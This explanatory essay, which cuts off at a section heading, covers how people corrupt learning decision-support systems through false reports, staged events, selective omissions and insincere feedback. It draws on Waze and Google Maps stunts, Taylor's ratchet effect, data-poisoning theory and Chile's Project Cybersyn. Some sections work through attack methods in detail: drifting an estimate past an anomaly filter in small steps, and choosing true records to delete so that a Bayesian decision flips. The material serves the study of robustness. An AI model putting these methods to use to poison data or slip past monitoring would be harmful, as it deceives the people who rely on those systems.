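# Can the people who feed a learning decision-support system corrupt what it believes?

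## What does it mean to corrupt a learning system through its experiences?

A decision-support system gives conclusions or advice to a person, who relies partly on them to make a decision. For example, a doctor may read a predicted survival time before choosing a treatment, or a judge may read a risk score before ruling on bail. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, education, policing, the courts and child welfare among the fields that use machine-learning systems of this kind.

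That picture is the system's world model, a stored account of how things are and how they behave, which the system uses to draw conclusions. It can be as small as a single number. Suppose a company wants to know how much one of its factories can produce in a day. Each evening the plant manager reports the day's output to head office. Chile tried this kind of daily reporting on a national scale in the early 1970s with Project Cybersyn. A program at head office keeps a running estimate of the plant's capacity, and that estimate, say 1,000 units a day, is the whole world model.

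The update rule is the procedure by which a new input changes the world model. A simple one moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new report:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reported output − old estimate)

If the learning system's estimate stands at 1,000 and the manager reports 800, the estimate drops to 980. In a fixed system, engineers measured the plant once and wrote 1,000 into the program. A false report of 800 makes head office think the plant fell 200 short that day, but does no further harm. In the learning system, the false report still affects the estimate the next evening, when an honest report of 1,000 raises it only to 982. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA, makes the same distinction between "locked" algorithms and those that go on learning in use, which may later give a different output for the same inputs.

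Many systems use a subtler rule than a fixed tenth. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method in probability theory, each possible explanation gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the new input. Nyberg and colleagues describe a doctor learning from a computer's forecast. The doctor expected similar patients to live six to twelve months with treatment, but the forecast is two months. Perhaps the forecast rests on records that included untreated patients, in which case treatment may still help. Or perhaps the treatment works less well than the doctor supposed, and it would be better not to treat. Head office faces the same ambiguity when the manager reports 800. The machines may have worn out, the day may have been a bad one, or the manager may have lied. If the designers gave the program no way to represent a lie, it will attribute the whole shortfall to the plant.

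Corrupting a learning system through its experiences means choosing inputs for their effect on its world model, without changing the software, which still runs exactly as its designers intended. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists control over training data separately from control over a model's parameters or source code. A plant manager normally controls only the data.

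### Four kinds of contrived experience

A contrived experience is any input that someone arranges to make the system learn what they want it to learn. An accidental typing error does not count, even if it does a lot of damage.

The simplest kind is a false report, such as a manager typing 800 when the plant made 1,000 units. Timothy Connor, a water engineer in Takoma Park, Maryland, filed false reports with the navigation app Waze after nearby roadworks led it to send several hundred extra cars an hour down his street. According to the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*, Connor reported a nonexistent wreck, speed trap or other blockage every rush hour for two weeks.

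A staged event is a real event, accurately recorded, that someone arranged to mislead the system. The manager tells the crew to work slowly, the plant makes 800 units, and the manager truthfully reports 800. The artist Simon Weckert staged an event for Google Maps by pulling a handcart of 99 second-hand smartphones along a Berlin street. He reports in Weckert (2020), *Google Maps Hacks*, that the street turned from green to red on the map, indicating a traffic jam.

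A selective report contains only true entries and deceives by leaving others out. The manager sends the figures for the days when a machine was down and omits the good days. A true report can also deceive by being vague. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) mentions applicants who disclose that they passed a test but not their score.

Insincere feedback misstates the user's judgement. Suppose the program shows the manager its estimate each month, and the manager reports whether it looks right. The manager thinks 1,000 is about correct but clicks "too high". If the program learns from such answers, its estimate falls, even though nobody has hidden or slowed down anything in the plant.

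People can combine these. A manager might run the plant slowly for one week in the month and then send in only that week's figures.

### Why an accurate sensor misses a staged event

Head office could install a tamper-proof counter at the end of the production line. If the counter reads 1,000 and the manager reports 800, head office knows at once that the report is false. Waze had similar checks. Its officials told reporters that the system can detect when a user isn't moving, and that data from other drivers constantly correct it. They said that after a fake accident report, the next ten people will report that the road is clear. Connor conceded that his reports "didn't do much", and within two weeks they had stopped appearing on the map.

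The counter cannot show that a manager is deliberately running a plant slowly. If the plant makes 800 units, the counter reads 800 and the manager correctly reports 800. But head office wants to know the plant's capacity, and output shows only that capacity is at least that high. A plant that can make 800 units and is running at full speed produces the same reading as one that can make 1,000 and is running at four-fifths of its speed. A more precise counter would not distinguish them. If a manager with spare capacity imitates a weaker plant perfectly, the readings are equally probable under either explanation, so by Bayes' rule they give no reason to prefer one to the other. The program's conclusion then depends on what its designers assumed about how often plants hold back.

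The handcart exploited this gap between what is measured and what is inferred. The Indian broadcaster NDTV explained that Google's method combines the number of phones on a stretch of road with their speed, and that many phones moving slowly suggest a jam. The phones in the cart were numerous and slow, but *99 smartphones create virtual traffic jam in Google Maps hack*, in Tom's Guide, observed that Google could not tell whether they were in cars. Waze cited motion as a check on people who lie from their living rooms, but Weckert's phones were moving. NDTV added that Weckert had shared no further details and might have faked the video, so the stunt is weak evidence about how robust Google's service was, though the logic holds for the plant even if the video was fake.

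A second instrument can make staging harder. A meter on the machines' electricity supply might show that they stood idle for part of the shift, so the manager would have to run them empty to avoid detection. Staging also requires the plant to forgo the 200 units, whereas lying does not. A counter that runs every day exposes a selective report as soon as somebody looks at the missing dates, but it can't detect insincere feedback, because no instrument on the production line measures what the manager actually thinks.

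### Why people do it

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) describes an early version of the problem. Earth has just defeated an alien enemy, and a giant computer named Multivac has been given the credit. Three officials then confess to one another. John Henderson, the chief programmer, thought the incoming data were unreliable and altered them by intuition "until they looked right" (quoted in Literariness, 2021). Max Jablonsky, who interpreted the results, knew that the machine was not working properly and adjusted its output. Lamar Swift, the head of the government, trusted neither and made the hard decisions by tossing a coin.

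Only Henderson supplied contrived experience in the strict sense, because Jablonsky and Swift stepped in after the computer had finished. He calls Multivac just a big machine, "No better than the information fed into it", and the futures journal Futuribles connects the remark with the programmers' adage "garbage in, garbage out". But Henderson believed he was repairing bad data. He did it in secret because the whole war effort centred on Multivac and anyone who spoke against it would have been replaced, as Tearle (2023) explains in *A Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s ‘The Machine That Won the War’*. So nobody could check whether his intuition made the data better or worse.

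Henderson, then, acted because he expected the system's conclusions to be wrong. Someone with this motive may be right and still have good reason to lie. A manager might be sure that the plant can make only 900 units a day when the program's estimate is 1,000. Under the update rule above, honest reports of 900 would take about three weeks to lower the estimate to 910, while a single report of zero would lower it to 900 overnight. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, note the same temptation in any system that takes an average, because contributors can misreport to pull the result towards what they believe is true.

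Other people accept the system's conclusion but are harmed by it. Connor did not dispute the accuracy of Waze's map. His problem was that the shortcut past his house worked. At the clothing chain Zara, demand forecasts drew on shipment requests from store managers, whose rewards depended mainly on their own store's sales. Huang and colleagues report that the managers frequently inflated their requests when popular items were scarce.

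The fullest old description of this motive concerns plant capacity itself. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor wrote that workers deliberately slowed down to keep employers "ignorant of how fast work can be done". According to Taylor, employers had in mind a maximum that each class of worker ought to earn in a day. Once an employer had proof that a man could do more, the man would sooner or later have to do it, for little or no extra pay. Economists call this incentive to hold back, when good results today raise tomorrow's target, the ratchet effect. Employers judged a fair pace by their own experience, casual observation and records of the quickest time for each job, so workers made sure that nobody set a new record. In effect, the employer's records were a world model, which workers kept inaccurate by using slow shifts as staged events.

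Some people also object to the system itself, whatever its conclusions, and Weckert may be one of them. The page for his handcart piece carries an essay on whether digital maps exercise power over their users, and the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award* lists "social activism" among the elements of the work. Taylor thought he saw plain hostility on the shop floor too. After two or three cuts in the rate per piece, he wrote, men came to regard the employer as an antagonist and would hold down the output of their machines even when a large increase would have taken no extra effort. This suggests hostility, but a worker who expects another cut also has a selfish reason to limit output. Taylor was also promoting his own method of management as the cure, and he relied on observations from his career, which are less persuasive than a count would have been.

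Motive determines what would make the behaviour stop. Henderson would have had no reason to change data he trusted. Connor wanted the cars gone, and a more accurate map would only have sent him more of them. Better conclusions may even make matters worse for someone who wants the system gone, since they give everyone else a reason to keep it.

### Data poisoning, strategic classification and strategic reporting

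Researchers have studied several similar problems, though writers do not always use the names for them strictly. *Waze Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2016) applies the term to false traffic reports. NIST defines data poisoning more narrowly, as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a model's training data and inserts or modifies samples. If the capacity program trains on the daily figures, a manager who types 800 instead of 1,000 is poisoning data. The slow shift fits this definition less well, because nobody has altered a record. It most resembles what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training examples but has no control over the labels, the answers attached to them.

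In strategic classification, people change their own features to get a better verdict from a rule they already know. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that finds that the number of books in a household is a good predictor of a child's success. If admission depends on books, parents can buy many and leave them unread. The paper models this as a game between "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury publishes a rule that returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant sees the rule and can then alter its own features, at a cost. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a Contestant who would be rejected makes the lowest-cost change that wins acceptance if that cost is below 2, and otherwise changes nothing. Jury is rewarded for giving the verdict that the original features deserved.

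The parents want a place for one child and do not care what the school learns about books. The admission rule stays fixed while they apply. But if the school retrains next year on this year's applicants, the books from the attics will be in the data, and a trick aimed at one decision will have distorted the model. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) studies this loop for bank loans. It distinguishes a borrower's real income from their declared income. Improving raises both at a high cost, while faking raises only the declared income at a low cost. In the paper's model, lenders who readjust faster can end up in a worse state, in which faking by unqualified borrowers prevails. By this distinction, a deliberately slow shift at the plant counts as faking even though every number is true, because it changes what head office can observe without changing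 the plant's real capacity.

Aryal and colleagues distinguish both problems from strategic reporting of a dataset, in which a user holds private data and decides what to tell the system before it learns anything. The user gives up nothing by sending the report and the learner cannot verify it, so economists call it cheap talk. Aryal and colleagues describe work on data poisoning as modeling a learner that trains directly on corrupted samples. In strategic reporting, the learner takes the user's interest into account when interpreting the report, much as a buyer discounts a seller's praise.

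People who distort their reports do so for different reasons. *Crowd & Prejudice*, a 2012 paper on paid workers who label data, credits Dekel, Fischer and colleagues with opening the study of people who misreport to steer what a system learns. The paper itself concerns workers who want only to look competent and keep the job. Their bluffing can damage a model, but it is not contrived experience, because they do not care what the model learns. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) adds people who worry about their privacy and people who want accurate results for their own case, even at the expense of everyone else's.

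None of these literatures fully covers the plant manager's case. The figure the manager sends in this evening affects how head office judges the plant tomorrow, and it also trains the program that will do the judging. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) explains that this setting is hard for a classifier that learns as cases arrive because there is no useful source of unmanipulated data. Rejecting everyone for an initial period would remove any gain from pretending, but it would not yield a representative sample, because the cases can arrive in any order. Head office has much the same problem, since it has no records from days when the manager had nothing to gain from the number.

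## How far can a few false inputs move the system's conclusions?

A single report of zero cut the plant's capacity estimate by 100 units. Under another update rule, the same report might move the estimate by one unit or not at all. The damage depends on how the rule combines a false input with the other inputs, and on how many of those inputs come from the same person.

### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

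Suppose ten supervisors each report how many units an hour a production line can make. Nine report 100, and one, who wants a higher figure, reports 200. The mean is (9 × 100 + 200) / 10 = 110. The median is the middle value when the reports are sorted by size. With ten reports, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 100, so the lie doesn't change it.

If the tenth supervisor instead reports 1,000,100, the mean rises to 100,100 and the median is still 100. Statisticians call the share of false inputs an estimate can tolerate before they can push it arbitrarily far its breakdown point. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one sufficiently large lie can outweigh any number of honest reports. The median of ten reports can withstand four lies. Five lies can move it as far as the liars like, because it is the average of the fifth and sixth values in order, and one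 of those can then be a lie. No rule that treats all ten supervisors alike can withstand five lies, because if five supervisors report 100 and five report 200, nobody can tell from the numbers which five are lying.

The median can be badly wrong even when liars make up less than half of the reports, since honest people rarely agree exactly. Suppose 80 honest reports are spread evenly between 60 and 140, with a median of 100, and 20 liars all report values above 140. The median of all 100 reports is then roughly the 50th lowest honest report, which is about 110. With 40 liars and 60 honest reports, the median rises to about 127. That error of 27 may be enough for the liars' purposes, even though they cannot push the median past 140 until they make up half of the reports.

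A low breakdown point also matters less than who supplies the reports. If one manager supplies all the daily figures, taking their median gives no protection, because there is no honest majority to outweigh false reports. The median doesn't protect against a staged event either. If the manager slows a line, all ten supervisors will honestly report its reduced output. The median can also discard a correct report, since the supervisor who reported 200 may be the only one who has watched the new machine run.

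### A limit for every learning rule

Even a cleverer rule than the median can tolerate only a limited share of false inputs. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved a limit that holds for any learning algorithm, no matter how much computing time or data it has. They considered a system that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into two classes. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary, who can make it anything. To guarantee an error rate below ε, the system needs that probability to be below ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10%, that is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

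The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose a program is learning which machines need repair. Of the machines that do, 90% vibrate heavily and 10% make a particular noise. That noise is either a whine or a rattle, and the other one is harmless. The program receives 110 examples labelled "needs repair", of which 90 vibrate, 10 whine and 10 rattle. A manipulator added the ten rattling machines if the whine is the real sign of trouble, or the ten whining ones if the rattle is. The manipulator can balance the examples labelled "no repair needed" in the same way. The program then has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it will miss a tenth of the machines that need repair. The manipulator supplied 10 of the 110 examples, or one in eleven, which is exactly the limit. Collecting ten times as many examples would not help if the proportions stayed the same.

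Kearns and Li's adversary is much better informed than a plant manager. It knows the correct answer, the distribution of cases and the learner's internal state, and it has unlimited computing power. Its only limitation is that chance decides which examples it can corrupt. Real manipulators will therefore usually do less damage than the theorem allows. Still, the limit is not far from what a system can achieve. For the simple kinds of rule that Kearns and Li studied, a program that searches exhaustively for the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples succeeds when the false share is below ε/4, or 2.5% in this example, though the search may take impractically long.

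Random mistakes do far less harm than deliberate ones. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Angluin and Laird showing that some kinds of rule can still be learned when labels flip by chance, at any error rate below one half. Chance errors tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas a manipulator can aim every false example at the same weak spot.

The limit is much tighter for a system that receives only one kind of example. Suppose a system receives only positive examples and has to learn a rule of the form "all of these features must be present", choosing from 21 possible features. Under Kearns and Li's bound, it can reach 90% accuracy with high confidence only if less than 0.1/20, or 0.5%, of its examples are false. A traffic app that received reports of blocked roads but never of clear ones would have a similar weakness.

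Learning also takes more data as the share of false examples approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number of examples required grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the gap between that share and the limit. Halving a small gap therefore requires roughly four times as much data.

A manipulator who can choose which examples to corrupt can do more damage than one whose examples are picked by chance. For example, a manager could wait until the end of the month, look at all the figures and falsify the tenth that would do the most damage. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases. If a share η of the examples is corrupted, the lowest error rate that a learner can guarantee without randomising its answers is η/(1 − η) when chance picks the examples and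 2η when the manipulator does. With a tenth of the data corrupted, those rates are about 11% and 20%.

Those two formulas are older results. Blanc and colleagues added results about algorithms that run in a practical amount of time. If an algorithm has to work for every possible distribution of cases, letting an adversary choose which examples to corrupt does little more harm than the rise from 11% to 20% suggests. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the difference between adversarial and random corruption can be arbitrarily large, given a standard assumption from cryptography. For some learning problems, an efficient algorithm does well when the corrupted examples are picked at random, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy when an adversary picks a hundredth as many. Blanc and colleagues built these problems to prove that such a gap can exist, so they do not show that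 ordinary forecasting systems are this fragile.

### Bayesian updating with a suspect source

Suppose head office's program updates by Bayes' rule and is 80% sure that a plant can make 1,000 units a day. In odds, that is 4 to 1. A day of poor output has a probability of 0.4 if the conclusion is true and 0.8 if it is false, so each poor day halves the odds. The manager stages four of them:

4 × (0.4/0.8)⁴ = 4/16 = 1/4

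Odds of 1 to 4 mean a confidence of 20%, so four days of slow work have turned a fairly confident belief into a fairly confident belief in its opposite. The program's arithmetic is correct, but the calculation rests on the false assumption that nobody arranged the evidence.

Now suppose the designers allow for that by giving each poor day an independent 50% chance of being one the manager would have produced whatever the plant's capacity. The probability of a poor day is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if the conclusion is true, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is false. Four poor days change the odds to 4 × (0.7/0.9)⁴, or about 1.46 to 1, so the program still assigns the conclusion a probability of 59%.

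Even this gives the four days too much weight. It assumes an independent 50% chance of staging each day, but a manager who staged Monday's output probably staged Tuesday's too. If there is instead a single 50% chance that the manager staged all four days, the probability of four poor days is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁴ = 0.513 if the conclusion is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 0.705 if it is false. The odds then fall only to 2.9 to 1, and confidence to 74%.

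Under this assumption, more evidence can make the case weaker. After ten poor days in a row, the program's confidence is back up to 78%. Even a weak plant has a good day one time in five, so an honest manager would probably have reported one by then. The unbroken run is therefore a sign of staging, and the program now calculates a 98% chance that the manager is insincere. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect for archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the tests used in cryptography to check whether a number is prime. They found that even a small chance that a single failure affected all the evidence makes high confidence very difficult to reach. In some of the cryptographic tests, ignoring this chance had led people to underestimate the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

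A careful manager would avoid the unbroken run by mixing in one good day for every four poor ones, as a weak plant would. Suppose the designers anticipate this imitation and keep the 50% suspicion. A weak plant would produce the same record with or without staging, but a strong plant would almost never show such a record unless the manager was staging it, which has a probability of one half. A long record is therefore at most twice as likely under a weak plant as under a strong one. It can lower the odds that the plant is strong from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so the program's confidence never falls below 67%. With a suspicion of only 10%, the record could be up to ten times as likely under a weak plant, and confidence could fall to 29%.

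The same floor applies to an honest manager. If the plant is weak and the program starts with a 50% suspicion, ten years of truthful figures from that manager will not bring its confidence below 67% without evidence from someone else.

### Changing a conclusion by removing true records

The Bayesian examples so far involve adding evidence, but removing evidence can also change a conclusion. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, calculated how few true records someone would have to delete to do this. One of their tests used a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. They imagined a regulator deciding whether to order protective work on a new home in Lake County. The work would cost 2,000, and the model's expected health cost without it was 2,188, so the regulator would order it. Deleting seven homes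 from the data, all in other counties, lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision.

Seven homes are 0.76% of the survey. They could affect Lake County because the model estimates each county partly from the others, which normally helps when a county has few measurements. The example favours the attacker, though. The authors chose Lake County because the original decision was fairly close, and they assume the attacker knows the data, the model and the regulator's costs.

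A second test used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The full data linked frequent flooding to higher zinc levels, with an estimated effect of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples reduced the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30, which left little evidence of a link. Those 20 samples were 13% of the data, a much larger share than in the radon case.

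To choose which records to delete, the attack draws many plausible sets of values from the model's current beliefs. For each record, it measures whether the values that fit the record well also tend to make the target quantity high. If they do, deleting the record lowers the quantity. Each deletion changes the beliefs, so the most effective versions repeat the measurement as they go. On the soil data, a version that ranked the records only once never reached its target, even with 40 deletions. Deleting the 20 samples that individually gave the strongest support for a flooding effect also worked much less well. The better attack removed samples that were spread along the river and were not the obvious extremes, so an inspector looking for suspicious gaps might find nothing odd.

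Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, had steered Bayesian conclusions by deleting and repeating true records, but their attacker had to specify a complete set of beliefs as the target. In the newer method, the attacker can target one estimate, one decision or even the system's uncertainty. In a simulation, Naveiro and colleagues increased the variance of an estimate more than tenfold while barely moving the estimate. This attack would suit someone who wants the system to look useless and does not care which way it errs.

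### Gradual drift past a filter

A manipulator can move an estimate a long way in small steps even if the system rejects extreme readings. Suppose a program estimates a production line's output at 100 units an hour. It discards any reading more than 10 away from its current estimate and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each reading it accepts. A manipulator who supplies every reading can send 110, which moves the estimate to 101, and then 111, which moves it to 102. If each later reading is also 10 above the current estimate, the estimate reaches 120 after 20 readings, and the program rejects none of them.

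A running mean is harder to shift because each reading counts for less than the one before. If the program already holds 100 readings, the first false one makes up 1/101 of the new total and moves the mean by 10/101. The second moves it by 10/102. After i false readings the total movement is

10 × (1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/(100 + i)) ≈ 10 × ln(1 + i/100)

Moving the estimate by 20 requires the logarithm to equal 2, so 1 + i/100 has to equal e², about 7.39. That takes about 640 readings. Moving the estimate by 40 would take about 5,400 readings, compared with only 40 for the program with the fixed weight.

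These are cases of two theorems in Kloft and Laskov (2010), *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The paper studies programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything too far from the average. Let n be the number of readings in memory at the start and D the distance the attacker wants to move the average, measured in filter widths (here, 10 units). If the memory keeps growing, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) readings, a result Nelson and Joseph first obtained in 2006. If the memory has a fixed size, nD readings are enough. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to a memory of ten readings, which gives the 20 readings above. Kloft and Laskov also proved that the fastest attack on these averages is to send every reading at the edge of the filter.

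The attacker in these two theorems always knows the algorithm and its current state, and can add readings but not alter existing ones. A manager who sees the program's estimate every month is in nearly the same position. The attacker also supplies all the new data, which is realistic for a plant with one reporting manager but much less so for a road full of drivers.

When honest readings arrive as well, they pull the estimate back. Let ν be the manipulator's share of the readings and d the distance the estimate has already moved. With the fixed weight, the false readings push with a force proportional to 10ν, and the honest ones pull back in proportion to (1 − ν)d. The two balance at

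d = 10 × ν/(1 − ν)

A manipulator with 5% of the readings can therefore shift the estimate by about 0.5 on average, and one with 20% can shift it by 2.5, no matter how long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov tested this cap in 2010 on recorded web traffic. For one attack, the formula predicted that the intruder would need 15.2% of the traffic. In simulation, the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

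The formula holds only while the filter keeps accepting honest readings, and this condition fails as the manipulator's share approaches one half. At that share the cap is 10, the full width of the filter. Once the estimate has passed 110, the filter rejects honest readings of 100 as too far away, so they can no longer pull the estimate back. Kloft and Laskov derived a similar cap for a system that stops learning when it rejects too many honest readings, but such a system needs a way to tell that the rejected readings were honest.

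*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives newer guarantees for an estimate with a fixed weight. These guarantees cover an attacker who watches the estimate and adapts each false input to it, whereas most earlier ones covered attackers who corrupt a dataset once, before training. The method assumes that each input has a fixed probability of being false, and it computes an upper limit on the long-run average error such an attacker can cause.

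Their analysis of averages assumes a weaker attacker than Kloft and Laskov's. False inputs have to stay within a fixed distance of the true value, whereas the filter in the plant example measures distance from the current estimate. If the manipulator had to stay within 10 of the true figure of 100, someone who supplied every reading could not push the estimate past 110, and someone with 5% of the readings would move it by 0.5 on average. The estimate climbed to 120 only because the filter moved with it. Fixing the filter in place would stop the drift, but someone would have to know roughly what the true figure was beforehand, and the estimate could not follow that figure if it changed.

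### The price of a long memory

A longer memory slows the manipulator down, but it also slows honest learning. Suppose the plant installs better machines and its true output rises from 100 to 110 units an hour, with honest readings from then on. With a weight of 0.1, each reading closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the estimate covers 90% of the rise in 22 readings. The running mean that starts with 100 readings needs another 900, because the new readings have to make up nine tenths of the total. At one reading a day, that takes about two and a half years.

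| Update rule | False readings to move the estimate by 20 | False readings to move it by 40 | Honest readings to learn 90% of a real rise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| Fixed weight of 0.01 | 200 | 400 | 230 |
| Running mean, starting with 100 readings | about 640 | about 5,400 | 900 |

Reducing the fixed weight from 0.1 to 0.01 makes manipulation take ten times as long, but it also slows honest learning by about the same factor, so neither gains an advantage over the other. The running mean resists large shifts better, but it learns more slowly as readings accumulate. After 1,000 readings, it would need 9,000 more to learn 90% of the same rise. Kloft and Laskov make the same objection to unlimited memory, which they say defeats the purpose of a program meant to keep up with a changing world.

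The filter also blocks correct readings when output changes suddenly. If new machines raise the plant's output from 100 to 120 overnight, every reading an honest manager submits is 20 above the estimate. The program rejects them all, whatever weight it would have given them, and the estimate stays at 100. Yet a dishonest manager whose plant still makes 100 can raise the estimate to 120 by submitting false readings that increase in small steps.

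## What happens when plant managers misreport capacity?

A manager can get a false capacity figure past a program that rejects large changes by altering the figure in small steps. If the false figure is in place before the program starts, the manager doesn't need small steps, because the program has never held the true figure. Project Cybersyn, which the Chilean government built between 1971 and 1973 to monitor its nationalised factories, is a good case for studying this. Its designer, the British management consultant Stafford Beer, published descriptions of how it measured a plant's capacity and tested incoming figures, so we can calculate which false figures it could have detected.

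### Factory figures by telex

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, promising a peaceful and democratic move to socialism. According to Eden Medina's history *Project Cybersyn*, by the end of 1971 Allende's government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it needed a way to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, wrote to Beer for help. Beer worked in management cybernetics, which applied ideas about control and communication in machines and living things to running firms. He arrived in Santiago in November 1971.

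The national computer centre could spare time on only one mainframe, but the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which could send typed messages over long distances. Beer planned for factories to telex their figures to Santiago, ideally every day. Staff would run the figures through a program named Cyberstride, and the factories would get a warning if something seemed to be changing. Beer reports in *Brain of the Firm* that by late 1972 the network linked about 400 enterprises and roughly 70% of the industrial economy was using the system.

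All the production figures in this system came from the plants because, as Beer stressed, nothing is produced at any higher level. A firm's figures combined those of its plants, and a sector's figures combined those of its firms. A false report from one plant would therefore have passed into every total above it, and a minister would have had no separate count to compare it with. Beer also wanted to feed the daily figures into a simulation of the whole Chilean economy and rerun a ten-year forecast each day, but he never got that far.

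The government had reason to doubt some of the people running the plants. It had replaced many of the old managers with political appointees called "interventors". Medina writes that many interventors were competent and dedicated, but others were not fully qualified and some were corrupt. The governing parties divided the posts evenly among themselves, whether or not each had enough capable people.

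Beer considered what would happen if a manager was "too corrupt" to report a problem. In his design, Cyberstride sent its warning to the plant first. If the figure had not recovered within a time agreed with the plant, the warning went automatically to the next level of management and continued upward, in principle as far as the minister. This deals with a manager who keeps quiet, but only if the problem shows in the figures, so a manager can still hide it by misreporting them.

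### How Cyberstride judged a new figure

Cyberstride first compared each new output figure from a plant with a sample of about sixty earlier values, to check that the new figure could plausibly belong with them. It then looked up the plant's capacity in a stored list, which Beer calls the lexicon, and calculated the ratio between output and capacity. Finally, it tested whether the ratio had begun to change.

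For that last stage the team used a method that the statisticians Harrison and Stevens had published in December 1971, weeks before the programming began. One of the consultants in London telephoned Beer about the paper late at night. Beer stayed up reading it, and the next day they dropped the technique they had just agreed on.

The method treats a series of readings as the product of three simple processes:

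reading = level + noise

level = previous level + slope + jump

slope = previous slope + bend

On an ordinary day the noise is small and the jump and the bend are zero. An odd-looking new reading then has four possible explanations. It may be ordinary noise that happens to be on the large side, or a burst of noise that will be gone tomorrow. Or the plant may have started to improve or decline steadily (a bend), or its performance may have moved in one step to a new level (a jump). The program uses Bayes' rule to give each explanation a probability and revises the probabilities as more readings come in.

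Suppose a plant's ratio has been 0.75 for weeks, with daily noise of about 0.02, and today it is 0.65. The designers have assumed that each day has a 90% chance of no change, a 6% chance of a blip, and a 2% chance each of a bend and a step. They expect blips and steps to be around 0.10 and bends around 0.02. A fall of 0.10 is five times the normal noise, so the program assigns almost no probability to "no change". It gives a blip 75% and a step 25%, because the two look identical on the first day and blips are three times as common. If tomorrow's reading is also 0.65, a blip would require a second rare event to explain it, while a single step would explain both readings, so the probability of a step rises to about 95%.

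This is a clever way to avoid both false alarms and slow reactions. According to Beer, the filter also became more sensitive whenever it detected a change, because change brings uncertainty. But all four explanations are about the plant, and none covers the case where the plant was fine and the manager was lying. The program also tested only for changes in the figures, so it could not detect a figure that had always been wrong.

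### Three ratios and a false capacity

Beer wanted a measure of a plant's achievement that did not depend on money. He defined three quantities. Actuality is what the plant does now. Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and constraints, if people really worked at it. Potentiality is what it could do if the managers developed its resources and removed constraints, using only methods already known to be feasible. From these he formed three ratios:

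productivity = actuality / capability

latency = capability / potentiality

performance = actuality / potentiality = productivity × latency

These fractions apply to output, where more is better. When less is better, as with the number of workers needed for a job, the fractions are inverted so that full achievement is always 1.

Suppose a plant makes 600,000 tons a year but could make 800,000 with its present equipment and 1,000,000 after investment. Its productivity is 0.75, its latency 0.80 and its performance 0.60. Now suppose the manager had told the government's engineers at the outset that the plant could make only 650,000 tons, and they had entered that figure in the list.

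| What the manager declares | Capability | Potentiality | Productivity | Latency | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A false capability | 650,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| A false capability and a false potentiality | 650,000 | 812,500 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The plant makes the same 600,000 tons in all three rows. Understating capability makes a plant that leaves a quarter of its capability idle appear to run at 92%. Performance stays at 0.60 because capability cancels out when the two ratios are multiplied. A manager who wants to improve that figure has to understate potentiality too. If both are understated in the same proportion, latency returns to its true value of 0.80 and performance rises to 0.74.

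This hypothetical example follows from Beer's definitions. No Chilean manager is known to have misreported capacity this way.

The manager might prefer the second row to the third because it makes the plant look both efficient and badly in need of new machines. A latency of 0.65 implies that investment could raise the plant's capability from 650,000 tons to 1,000,000, a gain of more than half, when the real gain would be a quarter. A head office that sent money to the plants with the most to gain would favour this one.

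Beer hoped to use the same pattern, lower capability with higher productivity, to catch a different kind of bad manager. This is the irresponsible cost-cutter, who lets valuable people go and ignores research, and so raises productivity "by lowering capability". Ordinary accounts show this manager's profits going up, but Beer's ratios would also show latency going down, a sign of the damage. If the cost-cutter really cuts the capability of the plant above from 800,000 tons to 650,000 while still making 600,000, the ratios become 0.92, 0.65 and 0.60, as in the second row. So the ratios cannot distinguish a run-down plant from a healthy one whose manager has lied about its capability.

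The productivity and latency figures also depend on somebody revising the list of stored capabilities. If the stored capability stays at 800,000 while a manager ruins the plant by cutting costs, productivity stays at 0.75 and latency at 0.80, and nobody learns of the damage. To catch this, head office has to accept new capability figures from time to time, and a dishonest manager can submit a false figure each time.

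### Why a constant lie sets off no alarm

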